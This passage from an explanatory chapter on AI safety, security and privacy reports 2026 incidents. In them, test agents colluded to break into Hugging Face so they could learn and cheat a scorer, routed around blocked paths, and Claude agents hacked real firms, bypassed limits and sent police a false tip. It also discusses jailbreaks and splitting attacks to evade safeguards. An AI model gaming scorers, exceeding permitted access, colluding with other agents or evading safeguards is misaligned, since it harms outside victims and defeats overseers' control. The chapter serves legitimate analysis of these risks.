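| Wrong dose for an unfamiliar patient | Safety | Safety |
| Adversarial example | Security | Security, then safety |
| Poisoned training data | Security | Security, then safety |
| Stolen weights | Security | Security |
| Prompt injection | Security | Security, then safety |
| Jailbreak | Depends on the user's motive | Security, then safety if the output harms anyone |
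| Malicious user served as designed | Security | Safety |

### Does a broken guardrail matter if it hurts nobody?

Testers often demonstrate a jailbreak by getting a model to explain how to build a bomb. Critics reply that the instructions are too naive and impractical to create real danger. Qi and colleagues answer that the guardrail is itself a critical property of the system, so an attack that breaks it is a security failure even if the output does little harm.

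Security specialists often reason this way. Cryptographers call a cipher broken once someone finds a practical way to read the messages, even if no attacker has used it. Qi and colleagues argue that studying guardrails separately from the damage caused when they fail prepares researchers for more capable models, whose outputs could do much more harm.

The two sides are measuring different things. Suppose that *g* is the probability that a hostile request gets past the guardrail, and *h* is the harm that the answer would then do:

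expected harm of a hostile request = *g* × *h*

If one request in ten gets through (*g*) and the answer only repeats what is in a library book, the harm *h* is small and *g* × *h* is close to zero. A later model might know how to make a working weapon, which would make *h* enormous, while *g* might still be one in ten. The critics look at today's value of *g* × *h*, while Qi and colleagues want researchers to reduce *g* before *h* grows.

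The critics have other good arguments. A guardrail is only a means of preventing harm, and a developer can always make one look stronger by refusing more requests, including a nurse's question about lethal doses. Work on harmless jailbreaks also takes time away from dangerous ones. Some security definitions support the critics too. NIST's guide defines security in terms of asset losses with unacceptable consequences, so a jailbreak that produces a recipe found in a library would not count as a security failure, just as the flat tyre would not count on a vehicle that nobody plans to drive. Finally, the current value of *g* predicts its future value only if the developer keeps a similar guardrail.

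These reasons justify repairing the most dangerous weaknesses first, but not ignoring the rest, and the claim that jailbroken models are harmless has become less plausible. In July 2026, OpenAI tested models with some of their safeguards switched off, and the models broke into another company's systems. Nobody had jailbroken them, but the episode suggests what someone who jailbroke such a model might be able to do.

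Qi and colleagues also explain why a guardrail can work well for most users and still fail against attackers. Developers collect examples of forbidden requests and train the model to answer them less often. This reduces the average risk from requests like those examples, but an attacker looks for requests unlike them. If people in distress make 1,000 ordinary requests for a dangerous dose and a guardrail stops 995 of them, it may save lives even though a determined criminal can always get past it.

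### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software. The models ran as agents in environments meant to be isolated, but some reached the internet and, between 11 and 13 July, compromised part of the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

Hugging Face suffered most of the harm. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran their own code on 41 server processes, copied four private code repositories, and obtained passwords and some internal data. They also used customers' accounts on other online services and attacked OpenAI's research infrastructure. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data. Nobody was injured, so none of this would count as harm under the car standard ISO 26262, though it would under Leveson's definition of safety.

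It is harder to say whose intent was involved. Two staff members of METR, an independent evaluator, and one from the research group Redwood Research examined the agents' messages and written reasoning. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. Their reasoning showed that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task. They took part mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could cheat it, and because they were inclined to help other agents. One agent called the activity malicious and did not take part.

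OpenAI's staff did not intend the break-in, so if only people can have intentions, it was an accident and therefore a safety failure. If the agents' reasoning counts as intent, they acted deliberately, but to get a better score rather than to damage Hugging Face. Their actions are then deliberate faults without malice in the 2004 taxonomy, like those of the chemical plant operator who disables an alarm to save time.

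The direction test gives a clear answer once somebody chooses a system. In their incident reports, Hugging Face would correctly classify the event as a security failure, because the environment harmed its system, and OpenAI would correctly classify the same event as a safety failure, because its system harmed the environment.

The agents also behaved like attackers in finding a new route after the old ones were blocked, which is the behaviour that matters most to a defender. OpenAI noticed in early July that agents had taken over one of its internal servers, and it blocked the routes they had used. It resumed the tests on 7 July, and on 8 July agents reached the internet by another route. An accidental hazard such as electrical noise does not search for a way around a defence, so Hugging Face needed defences suited to an intelligent opponent, even though no person was attacking it.

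The company, the evaluators and the authorities described the event differently. OpenAI (2026) announced it under the heading "Security" and called it "an unprecedented cyber incident". In its later technical report, OpenAI put the lessons for security and for alignment in separate chapters, and acknowledged that such behaviour does not always fit traditional categories of safety or security incident. METR called it a misalignment incident. The Los Angeles Times reported that California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. These descriptions are compatible, because OpenAI's announcement concerns the effect on computers, METR's description concerns the agents' behaviour, and California's lawsuit concerns how the company acted.

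### Claude on real websites

Anthropic's cases involve less deliberate wrongdoing by the models. The company reviewed its past cybersecurity tests after OpenAI's disclosure and announced in July that Claude had broken into three real organisations. In September it added a fourth case, from January. The models were told that they had no internet access, but mistakes in the test setup had given them a connection.

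Android Authority's *Anthropic found Claude hacking real companies during supposedly sealed tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic called the first three cases a containment failure, unlike OpenAI's, because Claude had not broken out. An entry in the OECD's AI incident monitor, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), similarly attributes the break-ins to a malfunction caused by misconfigured tests, though an AI wrote the entry and it does not represent the OECD's official view.

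Anthropic's later analysis put more of the blame on the models. According to SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’*, the company also described their behaviour as reckless. In the January case, Claude Opus 4.6 considered that its target might belong to an uninvolved third party in only 1% of the blocks of its reasoning. When Anthropic questioned it afterwards, it described the target as built for the exercise in 79% of its answers, and as a real machine that was still part of the exercise in the other 21%. The model had also tried to end the task eight times, but the test prevented it. "Reckless" usually describes a person who ignores an obvious risk. Such behaviour falls between an accident and an attack, so the intent test cannot classify it.

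On 9 October Anthropic published a further set of cases, in which Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during tests and internal use. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* describes several of them, which had quite different causes:

- Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Its instructions ruled out logging in and sharing personal information, but not submitting forms.
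- In another test, the same model had instructions to stop before the final submission, but submitted forms several times because it expected one more confirmation page.
- Claude Mythos Preview met an error in a university's analysis tool and used a flaw in the university's server to finish its calculation.
- Claude Mythos 5 twice reached public data that agencies normally provide for a fee.

The first case came mainly from a gap in the instructions, and the second was a mistake. In the other two, Claude worked around an obstacle when it should have stopped, which Anthropic calls persistence. An intent test with only the categories "malicious" and "accidental" would classify all four as accidental. Judged by direction, all four are safety failures for Anthropic, though the university could fairly call the third a security breach.

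The harm was small. The police system marked the tip as spam, and no investigator acted on it. The Insider's *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве* adds that Claude agents filed 20 incomplete visa applications with the US State Department and that nobody processed them. The agencies that charge for data may have lost some fees. A more convincing tip could have wasted detectives' time or led them to an innocent person.

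Anthropic judged these cases much less serious than the earlier break-ins, on both alignment and security grounds. Khaama Press' *Anthropic Reports AI Misbehavior on US Government Websites* reports that the company distinguished unintended actions from deliberate attempts to cause harm. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites*, quotes a harsher statement from the White House about "unauthorised and fraudulent use of government and other systems". Fraud normally involves an intention to deceive, but Anthropic interpreted the transcript as Claude making up example content. The police department was less concerned with intent and objected that an AI system had presented fabricated information as though it came from someone who knew about a murder.

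### Insider or faulty machine?

The Next Web reported in October 2026 that Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, wants companies to treat advanced models like a powerful insider who might make a mistake or come under someone else's control. An authorised person should always be able to stop a model mid-task.

The main advantage of this comparison is that it doesn't require knowing what a model intends. Security staff already plan for employees who make mistakes, sell secrets or fall for a trick. They limit what each person can reach, keep records and withdraw access when something looks wrong. The same precautions apply to a model that misreads a form, one that obeys a hidden instruction and one that cheats in a test. They also apply to part of what happened at OpenAI, where agents first exchanged messages using access the company had given them for another purpose.

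But employees differ from agents in ways that affect the risk. Fear of dismissal or prison restrains most employees, and it is unclear what would restrain an agent in the same way. METR found agents willing to fail their own tasks to help others cheat. Agents are also much more alike than employees are. Of 533 agents that had been active on the message board before the attack, over 90% quickly joined the attack. Few companies have to plan for hundreds of employees attacking an outside firm in one afternoon. Copies of one model share training, so they can go wrong together, like two infusion pumps with the same software defect.

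The alternative is to treat the model as faulty machinery and look for the conditions that produce the fault. OpenAI found several. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in its test, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another came from those 198. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as one of the other 700:

(0.93 ÷ 198) ÷ (0.07 ÷ 700) ≈ 47

OpenAI also found that training had sometimes rewarded models for using tools in unintended ways, and that this behaviour increased during one of the training runs behind the main model. When OpenAI repeated the test with the standard instructions from its public products, attacks on infrastructure could be over 100 times rarer. This pattern resembles what IEC 61508 calls a systematic failure, which recurs under the same conditions until engineers remove the cause.

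The comparison with machinery is less useful for predicting the next failure, because OpenAI's agents found another route after the company blocked the first, and a worn valve does not respond to a repair in that way. Averages are also less reassuring. Reducing 700 attackers a hundredfold would still leave about seven, and one agent was enough to find a way into Hugging Face and share it with the rest.

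The insider comparison is more useful for designing defences because engineers who use it plan for someone who looks for gaps. The machinery comparison is better for repair, since people chose the tasks, rewards and test environments that contributed to these incidents. It also keeps attention on those people, whereas a company that describes its model as a disloyal employee may spend less time asking why it trained the model that way.

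### Who finds out, and when

Companies have established routines for reporting a security flaw, but had few for reporting an agent that misbehaves. OpenAI's own record shows the difference.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team sees an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alarm; staff trace it to a test and let the test continue |
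| 5 July | Staff open a security incident after agents take over an internal server |
| 6 July | OpenAI reports the flaw in the server's software to its vendor |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's production systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the break-in without knowing whose agents were responsible |
| 17 July | OpenAI asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether its own data are affected |
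| 19 July | A new alarm leads OpenAI to investigate more widely |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds the connection and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |

The software's vendor heard about the flaw within a day or so. By then, people at OpenAI had known about the agents' unauthorised communication for about six weeks, but the leaders responsible for incidents still did not recognise its significance. The missing category is probably not the only reason, because the staff who saw the alarm on 27 June could have misjudged the danger. Fortune (2026) stresses that OpenAI did not know its agents were attacking Hugging Face, so it could not have warned Hugging Face during the attack. OpenAI has since decided to send serious alerts to security and research staff together, so that staff can respond to an event without classifying it first.

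Victims may not notice either. Fortune (2026) reports that none of the organisations in Anthropic's July announcement had detected Claude before Anthropic contacted them, although in one case a malicious software package had reached 15 real systems. Anthropic began its review on 23 July, and the earliest break-in dated from April.

Philadelphia's police called the two-month delay in their case unacceptable. Claude sent the tip on 18 July, and Anthropic found it 72 days later, on 28 September. A duty to look for such events might have shortened the delay, but a duty to report them quickly would not have, because nobody at the company knew there was anything to report.

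On the day of Anthropic's October report, the Trump administration said that AI companies must now notify affected parties and deal with security incidents involving their models. A company might argue that a false tip is not a security incident and need not be reported, because the police found no sign of unauthorised access to their systems. The White House's phrase about fraudulent use suggests it would disagree.

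### What the public learns

The security tradition gives companies good reasons to withhold some details. Describing a flaw before it is fixed helps attackers, and victims may not want to be named publicly. OpenAI referred to one affected service only as "Organization 1". Anthropic left out most names in October at the request of some organisations, though the Philadelphia police published their own account.

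A safety investigation usually aims to publish the causes so that others can avoid them. In the United States, an independent federal board investigates air accidents and can demand evidence. METR had no such power, so it worked by agreement and spent six days on OpenAI's premises. OpenAI defined the period under investigation, and the two organisations agreed on seven questions. The investigation did not cover how well OpenAI's safeguards worked or how far the break-in extended. OpenAI could also remove non-public information and, for commercial reasons, limited METR to thirty verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning.

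METR says that its report notes any other removal by OpenAI that was important to METR's conclusions. It also admits that, while drafting and editing, it kept in mind that the report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators. That is a sensible worry for an organisation that depends on invitations, and a good argument for giving some investigators a legal right of access.

The label "misalignment" did add an inquiry into motive, which a security report might have left out. Investigators of an ordinary break-in look for the flaws the intruders used and what they took. METR asked why the agents joined in, and found that their main aim was to learn how the scorer worked, whereas OpenAI's first announcement had said they were after the solutions. According to The Decoder, METR wants companies to log such incidents and investigate the "motives" behind the most serious ones,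 including how training produced them, preferably with independent researchers. Publishing a motive helps attackers much less than publishing a flaw, so the usual argument for secrecy is weaker for motives.

### Who is liable

Whether a jailbreak is called a safety or a security failure can affect who is blamed, since a US court might blame the user for deliberately getting past a company's guardrails. A company therefore has a reason to describe a harmful answer as the result of an attack, while someone who received dangerous advice after asking an ordinary question has a reason to describe it as a defect.

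The 2026 incidents had no such user. California's claim that the Hugging Face attack was foreseeable is the kind of argument a plaintiff makes in a negligence case, and it does not require anyone to have wanted the attack. OpenAI could reply that the incident was unprecedented. The alarms in May, June and early July weaken that reply, and OpenAI concedes in its technical report that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. But a court would have to decide what a careful company would have understood at the time, and the industry has few settled standards.

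Criminal law fits these cases less well. The main federal hacking law in the United States concerns people who gain access intentionally, so a prosecutor would have to show that somebody at the company intended the access, or find an offence that requires only carelessness. US prosecutors can also decline a case. Ilia Kolochenko, a lawyer who founded the security company ImmuniWeb, told SC Media that prosecutors must investigate a victim's complaint and indict the offender if an offence is plausible, but this overstates the duty of US prosecutors.

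Treating a model as an insider would not necessarily protect its developer, because many legal systems hold employers responsible for what their staff do in the course of their work. Treating it as a machine also exposes the developer to claims of negligence or a defective product. A developer's best defense is usually that an outsider caused the harm, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had an outsider to blame.

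## What does privacy mean for AI systems?

An AI model can reveal personal information without anyone breaking into a system or getting past a guardrail. Researchers use "privacy" for at least four such problems:

- memorisation, where a model repeats personal data from its training set
- membership inference, where an outsider works out whether a person's data were in that set
- attribute inference, where a model deduces private facts that nobody disclosed
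- agent disclosure, where an AI agent passes information to the wrong recipient.

### Repeating the training data

A language model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Sometimes the most likely continuation of a passage is exactly what followed it in the training text. According to *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026), early attackers extracted hundreds of training passages word for word, and later studies found that models memorise more when they are larger and when text is repeated in the training data.

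Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026), in *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, collected 483 real email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses (which identify devices on the internet) from a public training set. They gave each model up to 80 tokens of the text preceding each item and checked whether it produced the item exactly. The largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, did so for 13.6% of the items.

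| Type of data | Smallest model (160 million parameters) | Largest model (6.9 billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Email addresses | 2.3% | 19.6% |
| IP addresses | 4.7% | 14.2% |
| US phone numbers | 1.6% | 3.3% |
| US phone numbers with country code | 1.2% | 4.9% |

A model can reproduce personal data exactly without having memorized it. If the text before an email address names Jane Smith and her university, a model may infer the address from the usual pattern. Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, tested this in 32 languages by measuring how much of each address or number already appeared in the prompt. The largest model tested reproduced only about 1% of email addresses, mostly where the prompt contained most of the address. When the prompt contained little of it, the success rate fell to almost zero.

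They used different models and training data, so their result does not refute the 13.6%, but some of those matches may also have been guesses. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) recommends comparing training text with similar text the model has never seen. One model completed unseen ten-token passages from Wikipedia about 24% as often as passages from its training data, so roughly a quarter of the passages it seemed to have memorized could have been predictable text.

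A stranger who gets Jane Smith's address from a model can misuse it whether the model memorized or guessed it. But the fix depends on which happened, because removing the address from the training data will not stop a model from guessing it.

### Testing whether someone's data were used

Suppose an addiction clinic trains a model on its patients' records. Anyone who can tell that a person's record was in the training set learns that the person was a patient, even without reading the record.

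*Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models* (2025) traces membership inference attacks to work by Shokri and colleagues. Models usually predict their training examples slightly better than new ones, but some text is easy for any model to predict. The attacker therefore trains some reference models with the record in question and some without it, then checks which group the target model resembles.

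Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained over 4,000 reference models to test a strong version of the attack. They scored it by how often it ranked a random training example above a random outside example, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect attack scores 1. When models saw each example once, as is common in large training runs, the attack's best score was 0.699. Against the largest model, with about a billion parameters, it scored 0.553. Training another model for two passes over half as much data raised the attack's score from 0.620 to 0.744.

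These results are fairly reassuring for large general models, but less so for the clinic, which would probably fine-tune an existing model (train it further on a smaller dataset). *Beyond Data Privacy* (2025) reports that the attacks work markedly better on fine-tuned models. Hayes and colleagues also found no correlation between how easily an attacker could detect an example and how easily they could extract it, so a clinic that finds no memorised records still has to test for membership inference.

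### Working out what nobody disclosed

Language models can infer a writer's location, age or income from ordinary text, as *Beyond PII* (2025) explains. For example, someone who complains about a particular tram line has probably revealed their city. A model can make these inferences even if the writer's data was not in its training set, because the clues are in the text it is reading.

*Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson et al., 2026) tested whether an AI agent could identify 338 users of the forum Hacker News whose profiles linked to their LinkedIn pages. The agent was given summaries of their posts with names, links and other direct identifiers removed. It searched the web and correctly identified 226 users, but named the wrong person for 25. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4, or about $1.50 to $6 per correct identification.

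These users had not tried to hide, so people who write under a pseudonym would usually be harder to identify. But the agent also identified 9 of 33 scientists from partly redacted interviews, although Lermen and colleagues had to judge those matches themselves. A skilled investigator could have followed the same clues, but might have needed hours per person. Pseudonymous writers have relied on that effort for protection, even if they never thought about it.

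### Telling the wrong person

*Capable but Careless* (Goel and Gurevych, 2026) tested 15 AI agents on 117 everyday tasks, such as sending a colleague a list of office supplies. The agents could see the contents of a simulated user's calendar, messages, to-do list and other apps. Each task had some items the agent needed to share and others it should have withheld. Nobody attacked the agents, but on average they leaked something in 67.9% of tasks.

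| Agent | Shared what was needed | Leaked something | Refused or avoided the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81.2% | 13.7% | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 44.4% | 18.8% | 41.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.6% | 98.3% | 0% |

GPT-5.4 leaked little partly because it did less, whereas Claude Opus 4.7 usually completed the task and left out the private items. The rates are useful for comparing agents but do not show how often agents leak in daily use, because Goel and Gurevych searched for tasks on which other models leaked.

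Some of the judgements are also debatable. In one test, a user asked Claude Opus 4.7 to check the to-do list and send Nora a status update listing what remained. It sent all 12 items, including reminders about a vet and a dry-cleaner, and the scorer counted those as leaks. A user might well have wanted them left out, but the agent followed the request literally. Goel and Gurevych accept that judgements about what is appropriate vary between cultures, organisations and users.

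Instructing three of the agents to name the recipient and consider what suited that person before writing reduced leaks in the tasks they attempted from 51.7% to 16.2%. The agents also shared the necessary items more often. A separate filter with no information about the task also reduced leaks, but it removed so much that the share of useful messages fell from 63.3% to 22.5%.

### Which problems are breaches of confidentiality?

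Confidentiality rules out only unauthorised disclosure, so it covers fewer of these cases than contextual integrity, which requires each flow of information to suit its setting.

| Problem | Is it a breach of confidentiality? | What contextual integrity adds |
|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | Yes for secret records, no for text from a public web page | Whether people who published an address for one purpose would expect a model to repeat it to anyone |
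| Membership inference | Yes, if the list of people in the data is secret | Little |
| Attribute inference | Usually not, if the clues were public | Whether the conclusion may reach this recipient |
| Agent disclosure | Only if someone has set rules for each recipient | Whether the item suits this recipient and task |

Stricter access rules would not turn agent disclosure into an ordinary confidentiality problem, because the user would need a rule for every combination of item, recipient and purpose, and few people would write them all. The same shopping list, for example, may be fine for the user's family but unsuitable for a colleague. Agents therefore have to judge some cases themselves, and they do so unreliably. *A Generative Model of Contextual Integrity* (Ebead, Formanek and Leibo, 2026) simulated conversations in which one model held private information and another tried to obtain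 it. The models disclosed the information to people who were entitled to it, but also to people who were not.

Attribute inference fits awkwardly even within contextual integrity, which describes information passing from a sender to a recipient, because the forum user never sent anyone their name. An analyst can treat whoever runs the model as the sender, but the privacy problem arguably begins earlier, when the model produces the name.

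### What private training and deletion can promise

Developers can train a model with differential privacy, the mathematical limit on any one record's influence. At each training step, they restrict how much a single example can change the model, then add random noise. In *VaultGemma*, Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025) at Google trained a billion-parameter model this way. Their guarantee has an ε of 2 per sequence of 1,024 tokens, so adding or removing one sequence can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most about 7.4 (e²), apart from a very small allowance. They tested about a million samples of training text and detected no memorisation.

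The guarantee applies to individual sequences, not to people. If Jane Smith's phone number appears in three sequences, the limit for all three together is e⁶, or about 403, which is a much weaker guarantee than for a single sequence.

Private training also makes models less useful. VaultGemma answered 11% of questions correctly on a trivia test, compared with 40% for a non-private Google model of similar size. Sinha and colleagues judged VaultGemma about as useful overall as non-private models from five years earlier.

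Differentially private training can also make models less truthful. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, fine-tuned a model on Wikipedia articles and had it write articles on the same topics. For topics in AI, 37.7% of its claims were correct after ordinary training and 31.6% after private training with an ε of 8. The original model, which had not been trained on the articles, scored 32.9%. The privately trained models made false statements in place of facts they had failed to learn, rather than only omitting them. In a hospital, protecting the patients in the training data this way could therefore lead a model to give later patients worse advice.

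Deletion is harder to promise, because removing a record from the training set does not change a model that has already learned from it. Sinha and colleagues point out that private fine-tuning does not erase what the model memorised earlier either. The surest method is to retrain the model without the record, which is very expensive for a large model. A developer can reduce the cost by splitting the data among ten separate models and retraining only the one that used the record, but each model then learns from only a tenth of the data.

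Researchers also try to adjust a finished model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on the record. This takes less computation than retraining, but the result is difficult to check. Cooper and colleagues stress that failing to extract a text does not show that it has been removed from the model, since a different prompt might still extract it.

Private training and deletion do little to prevent attribute inference or disclosure by agents. A model can infer attributes from forum posts, or disclose details from a user's calendar, when it receives them as input, even if it never saw them in training.

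### Where AI safety puts privacy

NIST's AI framework lists privacy separately from safety. Harding and Kirk-Giannini count privacy violations among the harms that AI safety should prevent, but observe that researchers often treat work on privacy as marginal. The International AI Safety Report dropped privacy from its list of risks in 2026.

People who design AI safety measures have to consider privacy, even if they study only catastrophes, because AI companies collect and read personal conversations in the name of safety. Researchers who study catastrophes do have some reason to leave privacy out, since a leaked email address will not kill thousands of people and privacy already has its own laws, regulators and specialists. But privacy harms are not always small. At $4 an attempt, a government could try to identify 100,000 anonymous critics for $400,000.

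### Reading conversations to detect misuse

The safety argument for monitoring is that some dangers show up only in what users write, sometimes only across many messages. Lermen and colleagues describe an earlier researcher who got past a model's safeguards by splitting an attack on anonymous interviews into harmless-looking tasks. A company that checks each request separately and then deletes it could easily miss such an attack.

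Companies may also be blamed for doing too little. British Columbia's government sued OpenAI after a mass shooting at a school, alleging that the company had not told the police about the attacker's ChatGPT conversations. According to The AZB's *AI Chatbot Crime Confessions Raise Questions Over Privacy and Legal Responsibility*, OpenAI's safety team had reportedly flagged the conversations in June 2025, and whistleblowers claimed that senior leaders overruled recommendations to contact the police.

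The privacy case begins with what people tell chatbots. They discuss illness, relationships and distress, generally without the legal protection that covers talks with a lawyer. Many also write about violence for harmless reasons, such as fiction, history or fear, as OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) acknowledges. Suppose that 10 of a million conversations come from people planning an attack, and that a detector catches 9 of them but wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 of the rest:

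false alarms = 999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000

Reviewers would read about 1,000 innocent people's conversations to find nine dangerous ones. Many people would accept that to prevent a shooting, but the reviewers could also send the police to an innocent person's home.

Stored conversations can also serve other purposes. International Business Times Australia's *Inside Project Lily* reports an investigation by the news site 404 Media that found OpenAI pays hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations in order to improve the chatbot's replies. OpenAI removes names and contact details first, but admits that its filter can miss identifying information. Some users had asked ChatGPT to keep the conversation confidential. Under contextual integrity, reading a conversation to improve the chatbot's style needs a different justification from reading it to prevent a murder. Users also need to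 know about it, and Constantin (2026), in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*, notes that Europe's top court has made the company that collects the data responsible for telling them.

Governments can ask for stored conversations too. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page counts 146 government requests for content in the first half of 2026.

Company policies in late 2026 differ between consumers and businesses:

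| Service | Policy |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT for consumers | People review conversations flagged for planned violence and may tell the police; the setting that allows review for model improvement is on by default |
| OpenAI's models for eligible businesses | Zero data retention is available |
| Claude for consumers | Anthropic keeps conversations for safety purposes |
| Anthropic's most capable models for businesses | Someone must keep prompts and replies for 30 days, either Anthropic or, under a new system, the customer |

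Gizmodo's *OpenAI Gives Us a Glimpse of How It Monitors for Misuse* explains that OpenAI's reviewers may contact the police if they judge that someone poses an imminent threat to others. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026), the company reported over 200 such referrals between July and September 2026 but did not say how many were justified. OpenAI also plans stricter limits on violent content for users it predicts are under 18. This prediction is a form of attribute inference, used here to protect the user.

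From 9 June 2026, Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* required the company to keep business customers' data for 30 days, even if they had previously arranged for it to keep nothing. Anthropic promised not to train models on the data, as Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Reportedly Rolls Back Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback* reports, but many business customers still objected. Engadget's *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* adds that OpenAI announced its own zero-retention arrangement in August.

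In November Anthropic began letting businesses store the data on their own cloud services. Rachel Metz explains in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* that customers hold the encryption keys while Anthropic's software occasionally scans the data for signs of sophisticated attacks. If it finds any, the customer gets the details, and Anthropic gets an alert but cannot read the conversations.

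Despite that headline, the new system still retains data. Popular AI (2026), in *Claude Fable 5 data retention may move to your cloud, not vanish*, had already objected that moving a compulsory copy does not remove it. A thief could still steal the copy from the customer, and a court could still demand it. But Anthropic's staff can no longer browse it or use it for other purposes, which improves the customer's privacy.

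How much safety the new system gives up depends on the threat model. It should work well against an employee who misuses a company's account, because the company has a strong reason to act on the alert. It is weaker if the company itself is the attacker, since Anthropic would know only that something looked suspicious. An attacker who spread an attack across several companies' accounts might not trigger an alert if the software scans each company's data separately.

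OpenAI is testing a stricter form of privacy called private inference, which would hide prompts and replies from the company even while its model processes them. OpenAI's reviewers could not read those conversations, so any check for misuse would have to run automatically inside the protected system.
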